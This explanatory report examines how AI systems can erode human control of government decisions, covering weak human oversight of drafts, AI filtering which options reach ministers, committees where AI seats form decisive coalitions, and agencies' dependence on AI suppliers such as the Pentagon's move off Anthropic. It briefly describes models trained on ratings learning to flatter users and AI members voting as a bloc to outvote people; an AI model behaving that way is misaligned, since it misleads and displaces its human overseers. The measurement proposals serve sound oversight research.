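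Reliance on AI may grow with use. In an opinion article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that in his own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. An agency could look for the effect by testing new officials in their first month and again after a year.

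None of these experiments measured officials deciding benefit claims. People in a laboratory also know they are being studied, and they often see wrong advice more frequently than they would at work. Both differences probably make them more careful than officials doing their ordinary jobs, so an agency has to run the test in its own queue of claims.

### Noticing an error without being able to act

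An official may see that a draft is wrong and sign it anyway, as some of the Polish clerks did. Similarly, according to the comment on Krueger's post, an institution's incentives can make oversight fail even when it could succeed, because people worry about liability or the institution responds slowly to failures they correctly identify.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, is a severe example of inadequate checking. Software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and produced debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to override the software, but many processed the notices without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

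To tell whether officials miss bad drafts or notice them and approve them anyway, the agency could put some of the planted drafts in their normal queue and others in a private session, with no names recorded and no targets. If officials catch 60% in the session and 3% at their desks, they clearly have the skill. The lower rate at their desks may be due to lack of time, fear of a manager or both, and the agency can find out by repeating the session with a limit of 72 seconds per draft.

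The agency should also track what happens after an official catches a planted error. If she reports that the system is using last year's income limit, somebody should check other cases for the same error. If officials in a unit report 80% of planted errors but nobody reads the reports, the unit has very little control despite its good detection rate.

### Whether oversight makes bad systems acceptable

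Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that rules requiring human oversight create a false sense of security, because people generally can't do the checking that the rules expect of them. An agency can adopt a flawed system because a human will review its output, and then blame that human when something goes wrong. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

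The argument fits the approvals officer well. Her signature assures claimants that someone considered their case, and it makes her responsible for 400 letters a day that she has no time to check. If the agency sent the letters unsigned, it might have to defend the system's accuracy.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they think better design can correct this, with trained staff, enough time, clear duties and several layers of oversight. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, not by whether a person is present.

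Johann Laux, whose proposal EDPS summarises, accepts more of Green's pessimism. He would design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be mistaken or biased. He would rotate them, have several people take part in decisions, let citizens challenge the outcomes in court, and publish the results of testing how well oversight works.

These replies show that oversight can be better than the kind Green criticises, but not that a particular agency's oversight is good enough. A planted-error test can help settle that. If approvers catch 3% of planted errors, Green is right about that agency, regardless of its procedures. His objection is much weaker for an agency whose approvers catch 80% of realistic errors, including omissions, and which acts on what they find.

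An agency could still misuse the test by planting easy errors and publishing the high score, which would create the same false sense of security. The test would be more convincing if the agency set a minimum detection rate in advance and committed to suspending the system, or hiring more reviewers, when officials fell below it.

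## AI control over which options reach decision makers

An official who catches every error planted in her queue still sees only what reaches the queue. Suppose a minister must choose a flood-defence scheme, and her department's AI system has cut thirty candidates to three. She reads all three, phones the engineers and picks the best. She would do well on every test described so far. But if she would have preferred one of the other twenty-seven, no record of her decisions would show it, because she never saw that scheme.

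Political scientists argued about this kind of power long before AI. Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1962, and again in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), that researchers who look for power only where people make decisions overlook "one whole 'face' of power". They called this other face nondecision-making, which means limiting actual decisions to safe issues by shaping a community's values, institutions and procedures. A researcher who attends every council meeting and notes who wins each vote may conclude that power is widely shared, even if a few people keep factory smoke off the agenda.

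Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, replied that nobody, including the scholars who introduced the idea, had done field research explicitly on nondecisions. He blamed the concept, which he thought made unrealistic assumptions about political life, and he objected to the data it required. Such data are hard to collect because there are countless issues a council never discusses, and most of them leave no record.

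A system that ranks thirty schemes and shows three must have processed the other twenty-seven, and an agency can save the list of those twenty-seven with their scores. If it does, agenda control by AI may be easier to measure than the kind Bachrach and Baratz described.

### Decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) treats agenda control as one of several ways people can lose control of collective decisions. Its model draws on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into one decision.

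The central concept is the decisive coalition. A coalition is decisive between two options if the group picks the first whenever every member of the coalition prefers it, whatever everyone else wants. It is decisive in general if this holds for every pair of options. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which applies similar ideas to combining the beliefs of several agents, distinguishes "locally decisive" coalitions from decisive ones. The sole member of a one-member decisive coalition is a dictator. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any member leaves. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any four members are decisive, but only groups of three are minimal.

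Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. They also describe three ways AI reduces human agency: people may lose decision-making roles, AI may gain such roles, or AI may shape the options that reach the people who decide. The process ends in a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices.

### A committee of five

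A committee with five seats and majority rule has $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ minimal winning coalitions. If AI systems hold $k$ of the seats, $\binom{5-k}{3}$ of these are all human and $\binom{k}{3}$ are all AI.

| AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

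There are always ten minimal coalitions of three members each, so replacing people with AI members changes only the coalitions' composition. The most important step is from two AI seats to three. With two, the three people can still pass anything they agree on. With three, the remaining two people need at least one AI vote to pass anything, while the AI members can pass anything they agree on without a human vote. Nine coalitions are mixed in both cases, so reporting only that number would hide the change.

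The table also treats each AI seat as a separate member. If two of the seats go to copies of one model that always vote alike, the pair needs only one of the three people to vote with it for a majority. If those people vote as if by independent coin tosses, the outcome matches the pair's vote seven times out of eight, and each person's vote five times out of eight. If a third copy replaces one of the people, the model has a majority. If the copies count as one member, there is then a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, which is Moon and Boudreaux's end state, although two people still vote. An auditor should therefore check how often the AI members vote alike as well as how many seats they hold.

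A single minimal coalition isn't by itself a sign of AI rule. A minister who decides everything alone forms one, as do five people who must be unanimous, so the auditor has to know who belongs to the coalition.

Most officials don't sit on committees with AI members. At the benefits agency, one person receives a draft and signs it, so by law she is the only minimal coalition, though her behaviour may show otherwise. In the earlier blind-decision example, one official disagreed with the AI in 100 cases and switched to its answer in 93 of them, while her colleague switched in 56. The AI was close to decisive by itself in the first official's cases, but not in the second's. An auditor could use switching rates like these to estimate the RAND metrics for ordinary offices.

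Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in the decisive coalitions of high-stakes domains, such as democratic governance and military applications. They also want researchers to develop tests of how AI systems affect human decision-making, alongside existing tests of capability and safety. RAND is working on "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could run with each new model. A minimum number of human seats would guard against the first two routes, but an institution could meet that minimum while an AI system chose which options the humans considered.

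### Five people and a shortlist

Suppose instead that people hold all five seats, so that all ten minimal coalitions are human, but the AI system chooses which three of the thirty flood schemes they see. Suppose also that the majority's preferences rank the schemes consistently from first to thirtieth. The committee will then pick the highest-ranked of the three. If the system shows only the schemes ranked 28th, 29th and 30th, the committee will freely vote for the 28th.

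This can happen without anyone intending it, for example if the system gives too much weight to construction costs. For comparison, a list of three schemes chosen at random would include the majority's favourite one time in ten, and the best scheme on it would rank about eighth on average.

The committee could refuse the whole list, but this protects it only if its fallback, building nothing, is good enough. If building nothing would rank just above the 20th scheme, the committee will refuse any list that offers nothing better, so the worst scheme it could end up with is the 19th. If building nothing would rank last because the river floods every winter, the right to refuse gives the committee very little protection.

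An agenda setter that can keep making proposals has even more power. Suppose five districts share a budget of 100 million equally, each district has one vote, and the setter wants the money for its own project.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Setter's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| First amendment | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Second amendment | 26 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 72 |
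| Third amendment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 96 |

Each amendment benefits three districts, so it passes if members consider only the current vote. After three votes, the members have given away 96 million.

More foresight would not necessarily protect voters from an agenda setter. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) analyse a setter who has no vote and makes proposals to an odd number of voters, who decide by majority rule. Everyone knows everyone's preferences, the voters anticipate later rounds, and the setter can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. They conclude that the setter has "dictatorial power" if preferences are manipulable, meaning that for every policy except her favourite there is another that both she and a majority prefer. Decisions about dividing money typically meet this condition.

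An assistant that redrafts a budget after every meeting fits the model fairly closely, especially if it has records of how members voted before, but a system that produces one shortlist does not. The setter in the model also consistently pursues a favourite policy, whereas a poor filter's errors may go in different directions and partly cancel out. The danger is greatest when the errors all go in the same direction, as they would if construction costs were given too much weight in every list.

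A filter can also limit the questions people ask about the options. *Questions as cognitive filters* (2025) gives a formal example in which Alan and Betty have to hire someone. John is the best candidate on the two issues Alan considers relevant. No candidate clearly wins on Betty's two issues, one of which Alan shares. If they decide together, they could use only the issue they share or all three, and the result depends on which they choose. An AI system that summarizes three facts about each candidate makes a similar choice for its readers, even if it includes every candidate.

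Sometimes an AI system acts without giving anyone a list of options. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, points out that cities such as Los Angeles and New York use AI to adjust traffic signals continuously, without waiting for approval. He argues that earlier choices about objectives, data and trade-offs have already shaped the results that reviewers of such systems see. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for holding people accountable for the visible outcomes but not for those earlier choices.

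If people made those choices, they are governing through software. But in Santoro's hypothetical city, officials let a platform set its own intermediate objectives. The platform sends more police to areas with many recorded incidents, and the extra police record more incidents there, so its predictions appear to come true. An auditor of such a system could count how many of its current objectives an official has approved and note the date of each approval.

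### Emperors and their secretaries

Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, looks for the same kind of control in Chinese administrative history. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the capacity to process the information that governing requires. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Emperors had the right to decide, but no emperor could read every report from such a large territory, so power tended to shift to whoever handled the documents. Niu gives three examples, one each about checking information, routing it and drafting replies.

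Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to revolt and needed to know which officials would obey him. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked the officials what it was. Some said nothing, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao secretly prosecuted those who had said it was a deer, and afterwards all the officials were terrified of him. The emperor could still question his officials, but he could no longer rely on their answers to check what Zhao Gao told him.

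The Tang emperors lost control of the order in which reports reached them. After the An Lushan Rebellion, they wanted military orders to reach commanders faster than the civil service could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time, the eunuchs gained the authority to move some reports forward and hold others back. This let them influence decisions without forging anything, because news of a famine can't affect the emperor's decision to approve a military campaign if it arrives afterward.

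In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the office of prime minister to keep executive power for himself, and then had more paperwork than one man could handle. A secretariat began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve the slip or write a different answer, in red ink. According to the dynasty's official history, he approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

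Some of Niu's modern equivalents fit better than others. The counterpart to Zhao Gao is training on human ratings, which can teach a model to agree with users instead of correcting them. But an official with a flattering model can still check the facts. The Polish clerks who, for fear of their supervisors, accepted profiles they knew were wrong are a closer match. The Ming slips closely resemble the benefits agency's draft letters.

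The Tang case is the most relevant here because it resembles the way many AI systems select documents. These systems turn a question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers, calculate how close each document is to the question, and pass only the closest few to the model that writes the summary. A file that describes the same problem in unusual words may never reach that model. The official who reads the summary can check the documents it cites, but she can't see which others the software left out.

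Niu's example of routing in a modern state is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a fraud-detection algorithm that counted dual nationality as a sign of risk. The authority sent families classed as high-risk into strict enforcement and debt collection. Officers could in theory review individual files, but in practice the classification was nearly impossible to overcome. In 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the result an unprecedented injustice.

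Historical examples can show that intermediaries have gained power in these ways, but not how often this happens. The Ming example is also ambiguous, because the secretaries may have learned to propose what the emperor wanted, as in Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions.

### What the ten-country panel supports

Niu also tests an implication of the theory statistically. If well-organised administrations deal with AI failures internally, a country's failures should become less visible as its administration digitises. The data cover ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu measures visibility by whether a country has any incident listed for a given year in the AI Incident Database, which draws on media reports and other public sources. Niu measures digitisation with the previous year's score on a United Nations index of online public services.

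| Outcome | Coefficient on the index | Standard error | Countries | Country-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any recorded incident, linear model | −1.004 | 0.498 | 10 | 80 |
| Any recorded incident, logit model | −6.337 | 3.190 | 6 | 48 |
| Rate of incidents per million people | −0.018 | 0.124 | 10 | 80 |

The index runs from 0 to 1. In the linear model, a rise of 0.1 goes with a drop of ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident, but with only ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of about 21 points to a rise of about one. In the logit model, the same rise roughly halves the odds. Niu reports this result as significant at the 5% level, but it would no longer be significant after a standard correction for having only six countries.

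The last row shows no clear relationship between digitisation and the rate of incidents. Niu takes this as a sign that digitisation affects whether failures surface, but not how many there are once they do. To support that reading, the model would have to include only years with an incident. But it uses all 80 country-years, which must include some without an incident, because each of the six countries in the logit model had at least one such year.

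Niu's measures also don't match the theory closely. The database covers AI incidents in general, including those at private companies. A good online tax service would probably not stop newspapers from reporting that a self-driving car hit a cyclist. The UN index measures online services, not whether AI selects documents or drafts decisions for officials. The UN also publishes the index only every two years, so the 80 country-years contain far fewer than 80 separate readings of it.

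Niu presents the panel as a plausibility check and acknowledges that it can't rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that capable states are safer. An administration can have a clean record because it solves its problems or because it hides them. Niu points out that Robodebt and the Dutch scandal both happened in highly digitised countries and attracted little public attention for long periods while the harm grew. But Niu chose these cases from failures that eventually came out, so they were bound to show that serious failures can stay hidden. Most administrations that attract little attention might work well.

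The panel is therefore weak evidence that digitisation makes failures less visible, and almost no evidence that AI controls what officials see. A better study would count only incidents in government systems and have auditors recheck a random sample of decisions in each country. If recorded incidents fell while the audited error rate stayed the same, failures were probably becoming less visible. If both fell, government was probably getting better.

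### Measuring what the filter leaves out

Within a single agency, researchers can compare the options decision makers saw with those they could have seen. The simplest measure is the share of the options they saw that AI first proposed. To calculate it, the agency records every option that reaches a decision maker and who first proposed it. If a minister saw 240 options last year and AI first proposed 180 of them, the share is 75%.

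In the flood-defence case, the share of AI-originated options would be zero because engineers designed all thirty schemes, even though AI chose which ones the minister saw. The agency should also report how many human proposals reached the decision maker, which in that case was three out of thirty.

A second indicator is how often officials adopt the first-listed or default option. If they nearly always do, the AI may be ranking well, or officials may be taking whatever is at the top. The agency can tell how much the order matters by shuffling it in a random sample of cases. Suppose officials adopt the AI's preferred option in 80% of cases when it comes first and in 50% when it comes second or third. Being listed first accounts for 30 percentage points of that 80%. The remaining 50% doesn't measure the AI's power, because a system trained on officials' past choices may be proposing what they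 already wanted.

The agency's software can also log how often officials open the underlying record. The most informative measure is the number of decisions in which someone opened a document that the AI's summary didn't cite. An official who checks every cited document has tested the summary's accuracy, but she has still seen only the documents the AI selected.

The most direct test is a second, independent search. A separate team looks for options without seeing the AI's list, and a panel judges which ones are serious without knowing who found them. Say the AI found $n_1 = 12$ serious options, the team found $n_2 = 10$, and $m = 6$ appear on both lists. The AI found six of the team's ten, which suggests that it finds about 60% of what is there. The estimated total is

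$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20.$$

The two searches found 16 different options, and both probably missed about four more. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. The estimate depends on the two searches being independent. If the team asks a model from the same developer for ideas, both lists will tend to omit the same options, and the AI's coverage will look better than it is.

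An omitted option matters only if someone would have chosen it. The agency could let officials decide from the AI's list, then show them what the second search added and ask whether they would change their decision. Suppose the second search adds a serious option in 60 of 200 decisions and officials switch in 14. The AI's selection then changed 7% of the outcomes, or between about 4% and 11% allowing for sampling error. The true effect may be larger, since people dislike reversing a choice they have just made. To avoid this, the agency could give a random half of officials the combined list from the start, but it would need many more cases to detect a difference of this size.

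Second searches take a lot of work, so it makes sense to save them for high-stakes decisions. An easier check is to have officials lay out their own options before they ask the AI anything. Boudreaux told RAND that he does this with his own ideas because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever a model gives him. The agency could then count how many of the officials' options were missing from the AI's list, and how many of those they still raised after reading it.

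Niu proposes recording what the system excluded, which he calls "negative provenance". Each important output would come with a log of the documents the model received, those the software found but ranked too low, and those it cut for length, with a standard code for each reason. At the benefits agency, such a log might show that the system left out 40% of hospital letters that supported the claimant and 15% of those that didn't. The difference could be unintentional, since supporting letters might be longer and more likely to exceed the limit. But the drafts would still be biased against claimants, and an official who read only the drafts would have no way to notice.

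The log covers only documents that the software found, so it can't include a letter that nobody scanned or a policy that nobody thought to propose. An agency that relies on the log alone would therefore miss agenda control that keeps an issue from being raised at all.

### Human staff have always filtered

The main objection to this is that ministers have never seen every option. Civil servants choose which proposals go up, in what order and with what recommendation, and every filter in Niu's history is human. A minister who insisted on reading all thirty schemes in full might have less control over the result, because she would run out of time and pick one almost at random. AI could even widen her choice, because software that ranks every scheme on published criteria might put near the top one that an official disliked and might have held back.

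The objection that filtering alone proves nothing is correct, so the measurements need a human baseline. The agency can run the same second search on shortlists that staff drew up before it adopted the AI. If the extra options would have changed 6% of decisions then and would change 7% now, the minister has lost very little. If the figure has risen from 6% to 25%, the new filter is depriving her of real choices. If it has fallen to 2%, the AI has given her more control than her staff did.

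An AI system that overlooks no more options than human staff do, on average, could still be more dangerous if every office uses it. Suppose that staff in each of two departments overlook 30% of serious options, independently of each other. Both will overlook the same option only 9% of the time, so one department can often correct the other. If both use the same AI system and it overlooks the same 30%, neither can correct the other. Civil servants aren't fully independent, since many went to the same universities and read the same newspapers, so the share that both departments miss would be between 9% and 30%. Researchers can measure the overlap by giving several offices the same question and comparing what they leave out.

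Ministers have also always received options from lobbyists, rival departments, opposition parties and journalists, including some that their own officials would have preferred to keep from them. An agency could track the share of a minister's adopted options that first came from these outsiders. It should also find out how the outsiders draw up their proposals. If the engineers' association and the opposition both ask the department's model which flood schemes deserve attention, their lists may omit the same schemes as the department's own.

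## Dependence of core services on particular AI systems

Departments that share an AI system also lose it together if it fails or its supplier withdraws it. How much a service depends on the system comes down to three quantities:

- The share is the proportion of the service's work that passes through the system.
- The loss is the proportion of normal output that disappears when the system stops.
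- The substitution time, one of the seven indicators, runs until a replacement performs acceptably.

These can differ widely within one government, as some invented figures show.

| What the AI system does | Share | Loss in the first week | Substitution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishes the wording of letters | 100% | 5% | 1 day |
| Drafts benefit decisions | 100% | 94% | 6 months |
| Translates emergency calls | 8% | 8% | 1 month |
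| Picks tax returns to audit | 100% | 0% | 1 year |

With AI drafts, 20 officials at the benefits agency send 8,000 letters a day. Without the drafts, they would have to read the files properly and could send 480, a 94% drop, assuming they still know how to do the work. The tax office would lose nothing in the first week because its auditors already have cases to work on, but by the following year it may have missed a great deal of fraud. An agency should therefore estimate the loss after a day, a week and a few months.

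The share should count every case that can't be finished without the system, however small the system's part in it. If an AI identity check takes two seconds but no payment goes out without it, the share is 100%. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) applies to AI the sociologist Charles Perrow's older argument that errors are hard to contain in systems whose parts are tightly linked and have little slack. A two-week stock of approved payments is an example of slack.

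The loss and the substitution time combine into a total. If $q(t)$ is output on day $t$ as a fraction of normal, and $T$ is the substitution time, then

$$\text{total loss} = \int_0^T (1 - q(t))\,dt.$$

If the benefits agency's output climbs steadily from 6% of normal to its full level over 120 working days, the agency loses about 56 normal days' worth of decisions. The agency has to define "acceptable performance" before the system stops, because otherwise a manager under pressure can declare the replacement a success on the day it's switched on.

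### Concentration, and what contracts hide

Economists measure how far a market depends on a few suppliers with a concentration index, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

$$H = \sum s_i^2.$$

A department that buys 60% of its AI services from one company, 25% from another and 15% from a third has a concentration index of 60² + 25² + 15² = 4,450. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would give the same index, here about 2.2. But if all three companies resell the same model, that model has a 100% share, and the index calculated by model is 10,000, the maximum.

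The answer depends on which layer the department examines. Suppose only the first and third companies use the same model, and all three run on one company's cloud servers.

| What the department counts | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Companies it pays | 60, 25, 15 | 4,450 |
| Underlying models | 75, 25 | 6,250 |
| Cloud providers | 100 | 10,000 |

The department's contracts may show only the first row, because they name the company that bills the department. That company may be free to switch models without telling anyone.

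The US Defense Department faced this problem in March 2026, when it ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products in work for it. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* reports that contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, said that most vendors would find it very hard to certify this for their entire supply chain and might struggle even to confirm that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. The law firm analysis *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) warns that some contractors may also have to identify indirect uses. If the department had already had a register of underlying models, it could have looked up most of this information.

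Even a correct index does not measure spare capacity. Two suppliers that each do half the work give an index of 5,000. If one fails and the other can handle only a quarter more than it does now, the service drops to 62.5% of normal. If the remaining supplier can double its output, the service continues at its normal level. The index also does not show how much of the service uses AI, so a value of 10,000 is harmless in an office that uses AI only to book meeting rooms.

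### How financial regulators find critical suppliers

Financial regulators already try to find out how much firms depend on their IT suppliers in practice. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for IT services. For services that support critical functions, the register also covers important subcontractors, how easily the firm could replace the supplier, and whether it has an exit plan. Exit plans must identify alternatives and set out how to move to them.

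Regulators then use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical to the financial system. DORA sets four criteria: how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that rely on it are, how much those firms rely on it for critical functions (including through subcontractors), and how hard it would be to replace. These correspond closely to the loss, the share and the substitution time.

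ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the first designations in November 2025. The list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre, telecoms and financial technology companies, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Google and Microsoft develop AI models, but the list does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

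DORA does not exempt AI developers. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that any outside company supplying software or data analytics to a financial firm counts as an IT provider, and regulators can designate it if it is critical enough. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* notes that a company can also volunteer for designation. Supervision includes annual risk analyses and on-site inspections, but the EU planned to start with only about 30 supervisors for the 19 companies.

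The list may miss important suppliers. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025) argues that some companies left off it could meet all four criteria, and notes that a global IT outage occurred the day it was published. A fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites but wasn't on the list, interrupted ChatGPT and many other services for several hours. A bank with no Cloudflare contract could still have lost its AI assistant that day.

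Britain's version, the critical third parties regime, lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can then require the supplier to test its resilience and report serious incidents. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers. Since then, nobody seems to have reported a designation of a specialist AI developer under either regime.

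Neither regime covers benefits agencies, courts or armies, though a government could copy the method. Each public body would record which model its suppliers use for each task, and a central office would add up the entries and calculate the index for each layer. The exit plans would be the weak point, because an agency can write that it would move to another model within 30 days without ever having tried. A short drill, in which a second system handles 5% of cases for a month, would give a more believable estimate of the switching time.

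### What interruptions reveal

An unplanned interruption is a natural experiment because some users lose the system while others keep it, for reasons outside the researchers' control. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the interruption from the effects of other events that week. If output drops by 70% in the offices that lost the system and by 5% in similar offices that kept it, the interruption probably accounts for about 65 percentage points of the drop.

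At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 professional users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days of the block, then recovered.

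The loss looks large, but the two-day recovery does not give a reliable substitution time. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found that Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. ChatGPT was still running, and anyone with the right software could use it, so some programmers had probably found another way to reach it instead of replacing it.

The size of the loss is uncertain too. In a later version with more than 36,000 users, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks, so an average can hide opposite effects in different groups. The episode is also dated, because in 2023 people mostly used ChatGPT as an optional aid and few organisations had built their procedures around it.

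Outages are more common than bans, but most end within hours. They show the immediate loss but almost nothing about substitution, because people have a reason to build a replacement only when an interruption is long or they expect it to be permanent. Outages can also exaggerate the loss, since an official who expects the system back after lunch may wait for it instead of working through files by hand. An agency can partly correct for this by checking how much of the delayed work its staff finished later in the week. If an outage delays 2,800 letters and officials send 2,500 of them by Friday, the lasting loss is 300 letters.

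### The Pentagon's attempt to leave Anthropic

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Defense Department had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign firms.

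The department was unusually dependent on one supplier. Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, so the concentration index for those systems was 10,000, the maximum.

Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Trump's order gave departments like this one six months to phase out the products. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing its services for "no more than six months". An internal memo dated 6 March, obtained by CBS News, set a limit of 180 days. The deadline was therefore 27 August or 2 September, depending on the starting date. The memo allowed exemptions only for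 critical national security work with no viable alternative.

Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, shows that the department had to replace tools built around the model as well as the model itself. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for intelligence analysis and targeting, used many prompts and automated workflows made with Claude's coding tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of it. Developers stood to lose the agents they had created to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to using Microsoft Excel for questions they used to ask Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement for classified or military networks could take 12 to 18 months.

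Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Military Times reports that some staff were deliberately delaying the switch because they were still building workflows with Claude, and that the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly in the hope that the Pentagon and Anthropic would settle their dispute.

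On 10 September, 195 days after Trump's order, the department's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October the department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and told MeriTalk the same (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

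If the announcement is accurate, the process took between seven and eight months instead of six. Michael said all the Maven work had moved months earlier. But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, cites several people who said the department was still using Claude the week before the announcement, including in operations against Iran. Nobody outside the department can easily check which account is right, or what the 90% was a share of.

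Seven to eight months is also a removal time, which may be longer or shorter than the substitution time. The department could have switched Claude off before its replacements worked well, or it could have had good replacements by June and kept Claude running because staff liked it. Determining which happened would require having analysts work through the same questions with the old system and the new one, and no such comparison is public.

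The available evidence is opinion. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Michael wanted the switch to look like a success, and the contractor may not have wanted to rebuild his systems. Vincent also quotes an official who can do in 20 minutes at home with Claude what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed this twelvefold difference on features missing from the department's own AI platform, such as the ability to build agents, and not on the platform's models.

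Even so, the case is useful for working out how to measure dependence. Most of the work moved sooner than the 12 to 18 months contractors had warned of, but some of it missed the official deadline. The last tenth may be the most important to measure, since departments tend to leave the hardest systems until last. If an agency reports only the date when 90% of the work had moved, it could overlook a service it can't do without.

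The dispute is still in court. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations as illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Lin accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, so a win for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to use Claude again.

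### When dependence amounts to rule

A service's dependence on a system doesn't show that the system influences what the service decides. Electricity would score near the maximum on all three measures, since almost everything a government does uses the grid, most of it stops in a blackout, and replacing the grid would take decades. But electricity doesn't govern anyone, because it works the same way whether an agency grants a benefit or refuses it.

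Dependence may give influence to whoever controls the supply. *The Concept of Power* (1957), by the political scientist Robert Dahl, defines A's power over B as the extent to which A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. By this standard, Anthropic gained surprisingly little power from being the only supplier on classified networks. It asked for two restrictions, and the department refused them and left. The department's dependence did give the company time, since the military kept using Claude through months of war after calling it a security risk.

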